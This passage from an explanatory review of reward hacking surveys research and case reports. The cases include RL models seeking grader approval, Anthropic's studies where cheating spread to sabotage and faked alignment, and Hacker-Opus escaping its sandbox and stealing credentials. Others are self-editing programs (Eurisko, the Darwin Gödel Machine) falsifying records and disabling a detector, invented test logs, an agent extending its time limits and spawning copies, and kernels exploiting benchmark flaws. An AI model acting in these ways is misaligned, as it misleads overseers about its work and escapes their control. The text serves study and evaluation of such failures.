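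The late checkpoint sometimes stated explicitly in its written reasoning that it was trying to satisfy the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the team's shorter account, gives an example in which a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data mentioned a grader that rewarded even ones. The model decided to satisfy the grader and answered 4. The researchers picked such examples by hand, so the examples do not show how common the behaviour is.

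This is the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can make a model's behaviour depend on its beliefs about scoring. It doesn't quite meet Turner's standard. The test cannot distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other aim. It also covers only one training run and mostly short tasks. The researchers had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably, so a small gap in a new model could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the documents failed to change its beliefs.

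Measurements of models' internal activity support the same conclusion. Højmark and colleagues cite a report on Claude Fable 5 in which Anthropic found that the model's internal activity differed between environments that were easy to exploit and those that were not, and that this difference grew during training. When Anthropic suppressed the activity associated with the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward, so a representation of the grader had some influence on behaviour, at least in this model.

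### Why training might favour reward-seeking

A trait can become more common during training even if the reward formula never mentions it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how traits spread under natural selection. Let s be 1 for responses that have the trait and 0 for the others, and let w be the factor by which an update multiplies a response's probability before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. If the update only moves probability between existing responses, then

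change in the trait's share = Cov(w, s) / (average w).

The covariance is positive when responses with the trait tend to be strengthened more than the rest. Suppose 20 percent of a model's responses mention the grader. Of these, 60 percent are correct, compared with 40 percent of the others, so 44 percent of all responses are correct. An update that multiplies the probability of every correct response by 1.5 raises the share that mention the grader from 20 to 21.3 percent. If the update were repeated until every response was correct, the share would level off at 0.12/0.44, or about 27 percent. The trait becomes more common because it accompanies correct answers, whether or not it helps to produce them.

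The paper tested this in a small artificial system where only a response's quality affected the reward. The researchers varied how common an irrelevant trait was at the start and how strongly it correlated with quality. The trait followed different paths even though the reward formula stayed the same, and the equation matched these paths very closely.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a formal framework for measuring the pressures that make traits spread. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, concerns one possible pressure, the variety of training tasks. The hypothesis is that more varied tasks make reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

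A calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose training consists of 1,000 updates, divided equally among several environments, and each update multiplies the weight of any strategy that earns reward there by 1.02. A habit that works in only one environment is strengthened only by the updates there, while the strategy of working out what the grader rewards is strengthened by every update. If this general strategy starts with a millionth of the weight of each habit, then with two environments its weight relative to each habit grows by a factor of about 20,000, which still leaves it far behind. With four environments, the factor is about 2.8 million, and the general strategy overtakes every habit.

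*Physics of RL* found that the less likely reward-seeking was at the start, the more varied training had to be for reward-seeking to take over. The relationship was roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability required multiplying the variety by about the same factor.

The toy model and the calculation show how reward-seeking could come to dominate, but only under the assumptions that the model sometimes seeks reward at the start of training and that doing so is rewarded on every task. The o3 results are consistent with the hypothesis but don't test it, because Højmark and colleagues compared stages of one training run rather than runs with more and less varied tasks.

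### When cheating spreads

In 2024, Anthropic studied whether mild forms of reward hacking lead to tampering. Its researchers trained Claude on a series of tasks that invited increasingly serious cheating, beginning with flattery, and then gave it a chance to rewrite its own reward function. Claude did so in well under 1 percent of about 33,000 trials. Turner cites the low rate as support for his view, since the model plainly could have tampered with the reward function and almost always left it alone. But the experiment also showed that a model can move from cheating at a task to altering the measurement without being trained to alter it.

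A second Anthropic study, published in November 2025, used more realistic training. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding environments used to develop Claude Sonnet 3.7, choosing only those in which the cheats would work. Particle.news' *Anthropic Study Ties ‘Reward Hacking’ to Broad Misalignment* reports that the model learned to cheat pervasively and began to sabotage safety work, cooperate with hackers and pretend to share its developers' aims. Further training on human preferences improved its behaviour in conversation, but problems remained when it worked as an agent or wrote code.

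The most useful finding was that the model's other misbehaviour fell by about 75 to 90 percent when the researchers told it during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable, although it still cheated more than 99 percent of the time. A model that misbehaved in 20 percent of tests would therefore do so in 2 to 5 percent. Researchers call this kind of instruction an inoculation prompt. The usual explanation is that permission removes the conflict between what the developers ask for and what they reward, so the model does not learn to treat cheating as a way of defying them. Højmark and colleagues note that training with the prompt can still have undesirable effects in other settings.

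Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, applied the same idea on a larger scale. They trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus models on 80 production environments they knew were vulnerable. In simulated security exercises, the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked outside companies' systems to get an answer key. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function. The version from before this training never made an unauthorised attack.

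Hacker-Opus seemed aligned when no grader was in view and misbehaviour offered no reward. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek reward beyond the task. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* notes that the model refused ordinary requests for help with terrorism, but Anthropic could get it to comply by making the request look like a graded task. The misbehaviour in the 2025 study was less confined, but the two studies used different models and training, so it is hard to say which pattern is more typical.

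Hacker-Opus is the closest case so far to the reward optimiser that Turner doubted training would produce. He has asked for a model that chooses reward over the task more than 70 percent of the time across varied settings, and that tries to influence the reward signal. Hacker-Opus's willingness to tamper meets part of that description. But the developers selected environments that rewarded cheating, so the result shows what reinforcement learning can do when its rewards are faulty, and is weaker evidence about training in which few environments can be exploited.

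### When the model is its own grader

All these experiments used external graders, though the models could sometimes tamper with them. The Price equation applies unchanged to internal rewards because it depends only on the size of each update, not on where the reward comes from. When a model grades itself, its grades are its reward, so a habit of giving high grades is necessarily correlated with reward. Africa and Ting's models could therefore have inflated their grades without representing reward.

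The argument about varied training applies less well to majority-vote rewards. Reward-seeking has an advantage under an external grader because few simple habits earn reward in every environment. With a majority-vote reward, however, a model can earn reward on every question by answering 0. More varied questions could therefore favour that habit just as they favour reward-seeking, and the habit is much easier to learn than reward-seeking. Ding found that collapse to a single answer becomes more likely with more questions, which fits this view.

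A version of the contrastive test could show whether a collapsed model has only learned a habit or is pursuing the score. Researchers could teach one copy of the model that training rewards the most common answer and another that it rewards rare answers, while users want correct answers in both cases. Both copies would keep answering 0 if the model had only a habit, but the second would start to vary its answers if the model pursued the score. The test might not work on the models used in most self-training experiments, which have 1.7 to 14 billion parameters and may be too small to connect what they were taught about training with what they are doing.

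It is also uncertain whether cheating on an internal reward would spread to other misbehaviour. The inoculation results suggest that the spread depends partly on whether the model treats the exploit as forbidden. A model that knowingly gives nonsense full marks might resemble the models that cheated on programming tests. There is less reason to expect wider effects from a model that drifts toward its most common answer, because it breaks no rule it could recognise. Inoculation is also harder to apply when a system writes its own tasks, because developers can explicitly permit an exploit only if they know about it before training.

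## Case reports: programs that rewrote their own code or rules

In the experiments described so far, a fixed learning algorithm adjusted a network's weights. A few programs improve themselves more directly, by editing their own rules or code and keeping the versions that score well. The evidence that such programs hack their rewards comes mostly from case reports, in which developers describe something odd they found in a run. In every case, people wrote the scoring rule. The programs changed only their own code, their output or the records used to calculate the score, and sometimes those changes were enough to raise the score.

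### Eurisko

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, conceived Eurisko in 1976 as a program that would discover new concepts and new heuristics, which are rules of thumb for finding further concepts. Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) explained that the program stored every concept and heuristic as a record with named slots. One slot held the name of the item's creator, and another held its worth, a number from 0 to 1,000. Eurisko raised or lowered the worth as it learned how useful the item was. In a war game, for example, it cut the worth of energy guns from 500 to 100 after simulated battles showed that enough armour made a ship immune to them. Other things being equal, it preferred to apply heuristics with higher worth.

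The heuristics could change almost anything in the program, including other heuristics and even the loop that chose the next task, which was a set of editable records. One of the first heuristics Eurisko created, H59, soon reached a worth of 999. Lenat's team was excited but could not see what H59 was doing so well, so they monitored it closely. They found that whenever the program made a conjecture of high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

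H59 could do this without representing the scoring rule. A program that keeps producing new heuristics may eventually produce one that writes its own name in the right slot, and the scoring rule will then promote it. This was a simple form of wireheading, because H59 falsified the records that determined its worth.

Lenat found the problem hard to fix because heuristics with full access to the program's code could also edit any safeguard he added. He eventually put a small core of code where the rest of the program could not modify it. Another faulty heuristic called for the removal of all machine-made heuristics, but Eurisko happened to remove it early on, so it needed no fix.

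Eurisko also exploited rules it could not change. Lenat used it to design fleets for Traveller, a war game in which players spend a trillion credits on spaceships, and its fleets won national tournaments in 1981 and 1982. Under the rules, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed a crew of 99 but carried 101, so the first hit left 100 people, which was still enough. Lenat described such findings as "synergistic loopholes rather than genuine naval insights". Because his goal was to win the tournament, they were not reward hacking, but they would have been if the goal had been to learn how to build warships.

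Lenat's accounts warrant caution. He reviewed the results every morning, deleting heuristics he considered invalid and rewarding those he liked, so some of the worth values reflected his own judgement. He credited himself with 60 percent of the Traveller win and Eurisko with 40 percent. In 1984, Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna argued that the published account of AM, Eurisko's predecessor, did not match what the program did. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown (1984) also asked where the meaning of AM's discoveries "really resides", and stressed how much depended on how the program represented its concepts.

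The story of H59 also comes from Lenat alone. The journalist George Johnson retold it after interviewing him, so Johnson's article is not independent confirmation. In that article, *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), the heuristic searched the existing concepts for those with the highest worth and put its name in their creator slots. Lenat's paper differs slightly, saying that the heuristic added its name as new conjectures appeared. Still, the doubts concern how much Eurisko and AM discovered by themselves, and Lenat had little to gain from inventing an embarrassing bug.

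### The Darwin Gödel Machine

More than 40 years later, language models can edit large programs competently. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used one to build a coding agent that rewrites itself. The agent is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, but it tests each change instead of proving that the change is useful.

The score was the share of tasks solved on a coding benchmark. SWE-bench tasks involve fixing real problems that users reported in Python software, and Polyglot tasks are programming exercises in several languages. The agent could change its own Python code, including its tools, its prompts and the order of its steps. It could not change the underlying language model, the benchmark or the procedure for choosing which versions to develop further.

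The first agent had just two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. Each of the 80 rounds then went as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions. It favours those with high scores and few offspring, but every version has some chance.
2. A language model reads the logs of the parent's attempts at the benchmark and proposes one new feature.
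3. The parent adds this feature to a copy of its own code.
4. The new version attempts 10 benchmark tasks, and more if it does well.
5. If the new version runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

Keeping the weaker versions helped, since the best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored lower than their own parents. Zhang and colleagues also tested two variants of the system, one without an archive and one in which the original agent made all the edits. Both improved less than the full system.

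On SWE-bench, the score rose from 20.0 to 50.0 percent. The best agent could view selected lines of a file, replace a single passage instead of the whole file, and choose among several attempts at a problem. The score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on the full Polyglot benchmark, and from 14.0 to 38.0 percent on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the run. The larger gain on those 50 tasks is probably due partly to selection, because the version that does best on a small set of tasks is likely to have been lucky on some of them.

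The SWE-bench tasks were not strictly a held-out test either. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, reprints the prompt used to propose new features. The prompt included the benchmark's official tests for the task the agent had attempted, along with the results. The agent did not see those tests while solving tasks, and the prompt called for general improvements instead of fixes for one problem. But information about the tests could still have influenced the agent's design.

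Stronger evidence of real improvement comes from moving the finished agents to new settings. These are the percentages of tasks solved by the original agent and by the best agent from each run:

| Run that produced the agent | New setting | Original agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with o3-mini as the model | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model | 19.0 | 59.5 |
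| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2 | 28.9 |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0 | 24.5 |

The agent developed on SWE-bench, in a run that used no Polyglot tasks, did almost as well on Polyglot as the agent developed on Polyglot itself. Tricks specific to SWE-bench would not easily explain this. Transfer in the other direction was much weaker. The agent developed on Polyglot gained 4.5 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the agent developed on SWE-bench. In another run, the system practised only on Polyglot's Python tasks, and the resulting agent did about as well in other languages as one that had practised on all of Polyglot's languages.

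### Invented test results

The agent sometimes reported tests it had not run. When the conversation became very long, the underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tended to write a tool call and its result as ordinary text without calling the tool. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, the model invented a log in which six tests of a database program passed in 0.001 seconds. It then wrote that this speed was expected because the tests only simulated the database.

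Sakana AI, the Japanese company that helped develop the system, reports in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the invented log became part of the text the agent worked from. As a result, the agent later proceeded as if its changes had passed the tests.

Sakana AI counts this as reward hacking, but the paper treats it as hallucination, the usual term for a model confidently making things up. The paper's description fits better because the benchmark ran its own tests afterwards, so an invented log could not raise the agent's score. It probably lowered the score by hiding mistakes that the agent might have fixed. Reward hacking would have been the better description if the agent's own report had determined the score.

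### The version that removed the markers

The researchers then used the same system to try to fix the problem, which led to a clear case of reward hacking. They scored each version on three SWE-bench tasks. On each task, a version could earn up to 1 point for not inventing tool use, and up to 1 more if it also used tools in every call to the model. The final score was the average across the three tasks, with a maximum of 2.0.

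To detect invented tool use, the researchers had the agent's code write special markers into the log whenever the agent really used a tool. If those markers appeared in the model's own text, the model must have been imitating a tool call. The researchers wrote the detector and hid it from the agent during self-editing. But the agent could still edit the part of its own code that wrote the markers, despite instructions not to change them.

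Version 96, one of two versions that stood out over 150 rounds, scored 1.67, the average of two tasks at 2 points and one at 1. Its ancestors had improved the logging of tool calls and tried several remedies, such as deleting a supposed tool result from the model's text when no tool had run. This remedy serves the intended goal, because the agent can no longer mistake the invented result for a real one, but it could look like cheating because it also deletes the text that the detector searches. Zhang and colleagues judged that version 96 had partly solved the problem without hacking the score.

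Version 114 reached a perfect score of 2.0 after only two edits. It had stopped writing the markers and recorded tool calls in a different format. The model still made up tool use, but the detector no longer caught it. Like H59, the agent had changed only its own records, not the designers' scoring formula.

The researchers caught this by reading the code changes, all of which are preserved in the archive. The edit looks like routine tidying. A comment in the new code reads "Use structured format instead of text markers" and does not mention the detector. The model may have connected the score with the markers, which appeared in its instructions, or it may only have been making the format neater. The system would have kept the edit in either case, because it selects versions by their score.

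Zhang and colleagues add that the agent hacked in this way more often when it could see the detection code. They give no rates, so the size of the effect is unknown, but the difference suggests that some of the edits were responses to the detector rather than accidents. Hiding the detector evidently did not prevent the hacking, because the detector still relied on markers that the agent controlled.

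### The AI Scientist

Sakana AI had already seen a program get around a restriction by editing code. In 2024 the company introduced the AI Scientist, which used language models to propose machine-learning experiments, write and run the code, and draft papers about the results. Another language model reviewed and scored the papers. The developers limited how long each experiment could run, but the program could edit the code for its experiments.

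When some experiments exceeded their time limit, the program tried to extend the limit instead of making the code faster. In another run, it wrote code that launched a new copy of itself, which launched another, and the processes kept multiplying until the developers had to step in and stop them.

Both incidents show that a program will sometimes change a restriction stored in a file it can edit. They were not reward hacking in the strict sense, because a longer time limit does not by itself earn a better review.

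### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models to write faster kernels. A kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processor, and CUDA is Nvidia's system for writing them. A kernel's score was its speed relative to the standard version in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, provided that the two gave matching results. The AI CUDA Engineer could only write kernels. It could not rewrite itself or the scoring code, but the scoring code had to run its kernels to test them.

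Sakana AI claimed that its kernels were 10 to 100 times faster, but outside users who tested them could not reproduce the gains. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reported that one of these users found a flaw in how the scoring code used memory. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes a statement in which the company then acknowledged the flaw. In several cases, the system had used the flaw to avoid the correctness check.

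*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes how such an exploit can work on KernelBench, the benchmark involved. KernelBench ran the reference kernel before the new one, so the correct answer could still be in memory when the new kernel started. A kernel that returned the contents of that memory would pass the check and seem extremely fast, because it would do almost no work.

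The company's researchers later rebuilt the system and examined the benchmark more closely. Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, report an average speedup of 3.13 times on 200 KernelBench tasks. When they excluded the tasks with exploitable flaws, the average fell to 1.49 times. Some kernels had shown false speedups of 50 to 120 times.

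Many of these exploits involved no tampering. Some tasks included redundant operations that a kernel could skip, and others gave nearly the same output whatever the input, so a kernel could pass without doing the full calculation. Since the benchmark tested each task with inputs of only one size and shape, kernels that would fail on other sizes or shapes could also pass. The lower average shows that most of the apparent gain depended on flawed tasks, but because it excludes those tasks, it does not measure how fast kernels that did the full calculation would have been on them.

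Lange and colleagues responded with a new benchmark that varies the inputs and starting conditions and measures speed in several ways. They also had language models check kernels before the hardware tests. These models were right 73 to 82 percent of the time, depending on the type of error, which is accurate enough to screen out bad kernels but not for a final check.

The false results also persisted after the announcement. The original report, Lange's *The AI CUDA Engineer*, had presented its archive of about 30,000 kernels as a verified dataset. Over a year later, *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) used the archive as a point of comparison, but had to filter it first. For each of 59 problems, the researchers took the fastest kernel marked correct, had it reviewed for gaming, and moved on to the next fastest if it failed the review.

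### Hyperagents

The Darwin Gödel Machine could edit its tools but not the procedure that proposed new features. *Hyperagents* makes that procedure editable too, so the program can change how it improves itself as well as how it does its tasks. The researchers tried the program on coding, predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers, and writing reward functions for a simulated four-legged robot.

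In the main experiments, the program could not edit the evaluator, the task data, the language model, the number of rounds or the rule for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues say they fixed these parts for safety, to prevent the program from gaming its evaluation and to keep the runs comparable. Lenat's protected core served a similar purpose.

The rule for choosing parents shows why this matters. *Hyperagents* gives each version in the archive the weight

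1/(1 + e^(−10(α − m))) × 1/(1 + n),

where α is the version's score, m is the average of the three highest scores in the archive, and n is the number of working offspring the version already has. A version's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its weight.

Suppose the two best honest versions score 0.50 and 0.48, and a third version tampers with its records and scores 1.0. Then m is 0.66. If none of them has offspring yet, the first factor is about 0.97 for the tampering version and 0.17 for the best honest one, so the system is almost six times as likely to choose the tampering version. Its weight falls as it produces offspring, but they inherit the edit and the false score. Once three versions score 1.0, m is also 1.0, and a new tampering version is about 75 times as likely to become a parent as an honest one that scores 0.50. A single accidental edit could therefore lead the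 system to spend most of its search on tampering versions.

With the evaluator out of reach, the program made gains that carried over to held-out tasks. Its accuracy at predicting paper decisions rose from 0 to 71 percent, compared with 63 percent for a human-designed reviewer. The starting score of 0 is misleading because the original agent failed only by answering in the wrong format, and guessing would be right about half the time. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 8.4 to 26.7 percent, similar to the earlier system's final score.

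The program also wrote its own tools for tracking its performance, and one of them caught a failure that resembles collapse. The agent was accepting 99 percent of papers and was right only 49 percent of the time. The tool flagged the imbalance, and accuracy rose to 63 percent after a correction. Unlike a majority-vote reward, the score was based on real conference decisions, so accepting nearly every paper produced a low score that the program could improve by changing its behavior.

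In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues let the program rewrite the rule for choosing parents, starting from random choice. The average test score was 0.491, compared with 0.428 for random choice and 0.532 for the researchers' own rule, but these differences were not statistically significant. The evaluator stayed fixed, so the experiment did not test what happens when a program can edit its own score. They propose changes to the evaluation process as future work. They also warn that hiding the test tasks does not stop a program from gaming the tasks it practises on.

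### How much the cases can prove

Version 114 is the best documented of these cases because the exact edit is public and the researchers checked that the underlying problem remained. It shows that a self-editing program can disable a detector without seeing the detector's code and despite an instruction to leave the markers alone. Theorists had predicted that a system would tamper with its score if it could, but they assumed an agent that chose to do so. H59 and version 114 suggest that random variation and selection may be enough to produce such tampering.

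The cases do not show how often such tampering happens. Sakana AI says that the Darwin Gödel Machine removed the markers "in some cases". The paper describes one version from a run of 150 rounds, but nobody has published a count of all the versions that tampered. The finding about visible detection code compares two frequencies without giving either.

People also noticed these hacks largely because the scores were unusually high. H59 came close to the maximum worth, version 114 had a perfect score, and some kernels seemed 100 times faster than standard ones. An edit that falsely raised a benchmark score from 40 to 43 percent would add only six solved tasks out of 200, and might look like ordinary progress. The known cases therefore probably underrepresent small and gradual hacks.

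Whether these problems become known also depends on who examines the system. Lenat and the Darwin Gödel Machine's developers found the problems in their own systems, but developers who find nothing rarely publish a report saying so. The company behind the AI CUDA Engineer announced its results before outsiders found the flaw, which they could do only because the kernels were public. If a company published only its speedups, a similar flaw might never be noticed.

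Most of the recent cases involved language models from 2024 and early 2025, which are much weaker than current ones. A stronger model might need fewer shortcuts, but it would also be better at finding them, and it is unclear from these cases which effect is larger. To measure how often hacking occurs, researchers have to count it across many runs and compare each agent's score with its results on tasks it can't access, as *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* does.

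## Audits: telling real improvement from a rising score

An audit of a claimed improvement has to rule out luck as well as cheating. A self-modifying system that keeps its best-scoring versions will appear to improve even if no version is better than the first, because some versions will score well by chance.

### Progress by luck

Suppose a system produces 80 agents, each of which would solve exactly half of all possible tasks, and scores each agent on 60 of them. If successes are independent, the standard deviation of a score is

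√(0.5 × 0.5 / 60) ≈ 0.065,

or about 6.5 percentage points. The highest of 80 such scores is on average about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. The best agent therefore scores about 66 percent and looks 16 points better than it is.

A chart of this run would look like a real learning curve. On average, the best score so far is about 60 percent after 10 agents, 62 after 20, 64 after 40 and 66 after 80.

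A retest on fresh tasks shows how much of the winning score was luck. If the agents are equally good, the winner should average 50 percent on 60 new tasks, and it has less than a 1 percent chance of reaching 66 percent again. If their true success rates instead vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of 80 would score about 70 percent on the original test. Only about 7 points of its 20-point lead would be real, so it would average about 57 percent on fresh tasks. Measuring a gain of that size requires a retest much larger than the original test, because the retest's standard error is 6.5 points with 60 tasks and about 2 points with 600.

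Choosing the winner by its score causes this inflation, even if the 60 tasks are hidden from the agents. Once developers use a secret test to choose which versions survive, the test is no longer held out, and they need another set of tasks that played no part in the selection.

The example assumes independent results, but agents built on the same language model tend to solve the same tasks, which narrows the spread of their scores. The Darwin Gödel Machine also ran for 80 rounds, but its gains carried over to other models and benchmarks, so luck is a poor explanation for them.

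A lucky score does more damage when each winner becomes the starting point for the next round. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* that a single falsely accepted rewrite can derail the rest of the search. Its inflated score also becomes the one that later rewrites must beat. If that score is 66 percent on a 60-task test, a better agent that truly solves 55 percent of tasks has only about a 1 in 20 chance of beating it, so the system would usually reject a real improvement.

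### An audit of code-optimising agents

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper, measured how much of an agent's apparent progress holds up beyond the scores it sees. The paper comes from Weco AI, which builds such agents. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) reprint the audit and extend it to larger programs. They are not the team behind Absolute Zero.

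The audit had Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 optimise code for 100 steps. At each step, the agent edited the code, ran a public evaluation and used the scores to choose which version to develop. The researchers kept a private evaluation for themselves:

- On 43 KernelBench tasks, the public score was the speed of a kernel running on its own. The private score was the speed at which a whole model trained with that kernel installed.
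- On 10 ALE-Bench problems, which involve tasks such as scheduling and packing, the public score covered a limited set of test cases. The private score covered the full set.

The researchers counted an optimisation as reward hacking if it improved the public score but not the private one. This happened in 73.8 percent of KernelBench optimisations and 46.8 percent of those on ALE-Bench. The KernelBench rate was high for all three models. The ALE-Bench rates are less certain because there were only ten problems.

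On KernelBench, the reported rate of reward hacking rose from 26.4 percent after 10 search steps to 57.8 percent after 100. The abstract presents these figures as hacking rates, but the results section describes them as the share of tasks with public gains minus the share with real gains. The hacking rate is at least this difference, because a task that improves only in private cancels out one that improves only in public. This may be why 57.8 percent is lower than the overall rate. Zhao and colleagues think early steps find most of the legitimate gains and later steps increasingly select exploits. Luck would also widen the gap, since the best of 100 attempts is usually luckier than the best of 10.

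Some of the exploits were clearly invalid. A kernel could gain speed by switching off the calculation of gradients, which training requires, or by working only for a narrow range of input sizes. But the audit's definition probably also caught some legitimate kernels, because it counted any private speedup of 1.0 or less as a failure, with no margin for timing errors. If an operation takes 5 percent of training time, a kernel that doubles its speed makes training as a whole only about 2.6 percent faster, and a timing error of a few percent could hide that gain.

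The researchers also tested retrospection, in which the agent reviews the history of its edits and scores and considers whether it is exploiting the benchmark. If it thinks so, later prompts include the warning. These are the hacking rates, averaged over the three models:

| When the agent reviewed its work | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After each step, with 10% probability | 81.6% | 39.8% |
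| After each step, with 15% probability | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After each step, with 20% probability | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best public score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

A 15 percent chance of review helped on KernelBench but 10 and 20 percent did not, so the drop at 15 percent may be partly random. Reviewing every new best score gave the lowest rate on KernelBench and the highest on ALE-Bench. Retrospection left the public score unchanged, so the search could keep favouring an exploit even after the agent had recognised it.

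### Overfitting and deliberate exploitation

The audit used one label both for overfitting, where an agent writes code that suits the public tests but fails in wider use, and for deliberately getting around the tests. SpecBench contains examples of both. It asks agents to write 30 programs, from a simple file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents can see tests of individual features but not the tests that combine those features.

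In one run, Codex had to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each program in the table and produced the stored output. It passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the run, Codex had written a genuine compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. The search chose the table because its visible score was higher.

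In another task, an agent wrote a database that passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones. The agent had written separate code for joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, and these parts failed when a single query needed all of them. Zhao and colleagues do not consider this deliberate, and when they inspected the programs, they found such failures were much more common than deliberate exploits.

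A single label has some advantages. In both cases the visible score misleads anyone who relies on it, and the hidden tests measure the result without anyone having to judge motives. H59 and version 114 also suggest that a system can disable or falsify a measurement without intending to.

However, overfitting and the lookup table need different remedies. When Zhao and colleagues let agents see tests that combined features, the gap between visible and hidden scores on one database task fell from 35 to 9 points. More visible tests would not have fixed the lookup table, only made it longer. The remedy was unreliable even for overfitting, since the gap on the C compiler task grew by 25 points.

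Some gaps between visible and hidden test scores also reflect a lack of skill or an incomplete test suite. Weaker models had larger gaps on SpecBench, although nearly all models did well on the visible tests. A C compiler written by Claude Opus 4.6 under human supervision passed 97.8 percent of the visible tests and 83.3 percent of the hidden ones. Most of its failures came from accepting invalid programs, because its development tests contained only valid ones.

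An audit is therefore more informative if it reports both how often the public gain failed to carry over and how often someone confirmed an exploit by reading the code. The 73.8 percent figure measures only the first. It is strong evidence that the public scores were unreliable, but it does not mean that the agents cheated in three-quarters of cases.

### Hidden tests and model judges

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that hidden tests did little to improve the detection of reward hacking beyond what a language-model judge achieved. The researchers gave coding agents 154 hard programming-contest problems. Each problem's folder included tests and the script that ran them, so an agent could copy the expected answers into its program or edit the tests. The researchers hid 30 percent of each problem's tests, up to ten. They also had language models judge the finished code,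 checked for edits to the test files, and reviewed the flagged cases themselves.

Clear cheating was rare on the 145 problems with sound tests. Codex and Gemini CLI each cheated on 0.7 percent of them and Claude Code on 2.1 percent. On the other nine problems, the tests rejected some valid answers or contained errors, and the agents hard-coded answers in 22 to 44 percent of cases.

The hidden test results were wrong in both directions. Three of Claude Code's solutions passed every test with a shortcut that did not solve the general problem. Some legitimate solutions failed a hidden test because they were too slow or missed an unusual case. On the problems with sound tests, GPT-5 as judge raised one false alarm and missed no known case.

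The evidence for the judge is limited, though. Only 12 cases of reward hacking were confirmed across all the problems, and GPT-5 caught 10 of them. With so few cases, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 52 to 98 percent. The human reviewers also concentrated on solutions that at least one method had flagged and only spot-checked the rest, so they could easily have missed a hack that escaped every method.

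GSO, a benchmark in which models try to speed up real software libraries, also uses a model judge. Its detector gives GPT-5 the tests, an expert's solution, the model's solution and written criteria, then takes the majority of several independent verdicts. On average, it classified about 30 percent of attempts as reward hacks, and 18 percent of all attempts were hacks that had passed the correctness tests.

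One of these cases shows why reading the code can help. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to speed up a function that selects rows from a table. The function can work much faster if the row numbers are consecutive, so the model added a check for this. The check looked only at the first, middle and last numbers. Given rows 0, 1, 2, 7 and 4, it would treat the list as consecutive, and the function would return rows 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The benchmark's tests included random lists, but a random list almost never has the right numbers in those three places. More tests of the same kind would probably have missed the error too.

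Requiring solutions to also achieve at least 95 percent of the expert's speedup removed most of the remaining hacks. Only 1 to 5 percent of attempts were hacks that still qualified. The GSO developers refined their detector by checking hundreds of the hacks it had found. This should reduce false alarms, but it provides less information about the hacks the detector misses. Taking the majority of several GPT-5 verdicts does not catch those hacks if GPT-5 makes the same mistake each time.

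These findings conflict less than they seem to, mainly because their hidden tests differed so much. EvilGenie drew its hidden tests at random from the same collection as the visible ones, so a shortcut that worked on one set could easily work on the other. Weco AI's private evaluation tested each kernel in its intended use, which can expose failures that more tests of its speed in isolation would not.

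The studies also counted different things. A judge looking for copied answers might not object to a kernel that is fast on its own but slows down training. Weco AI's agents had 100 rounds to find and build on a flaw, whereas EvilGenie's had ten minutes. Contest solutions are also short and easy to read. Gabor and colleagues cite another benchmark, ImpossibleBench, on which model judges did substantially worse with real software projects than with contest problems.

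A judge is also most useful while nobody is training a model to satisfy it. In Zhou's experiments, models trained on a judge's verdicts learned to write wrong answers that other judges accepted too.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants known opportunities to cheat, such as a hidden solution or a readable copy of the tests, and uses software to record whether the agent takes them. It therefore doesn't rely on a judge or a gap between scores. This method reliably counts uses of the planted exploits but doesn't measure exploits the developers did not anticipate.

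### When random rewards work

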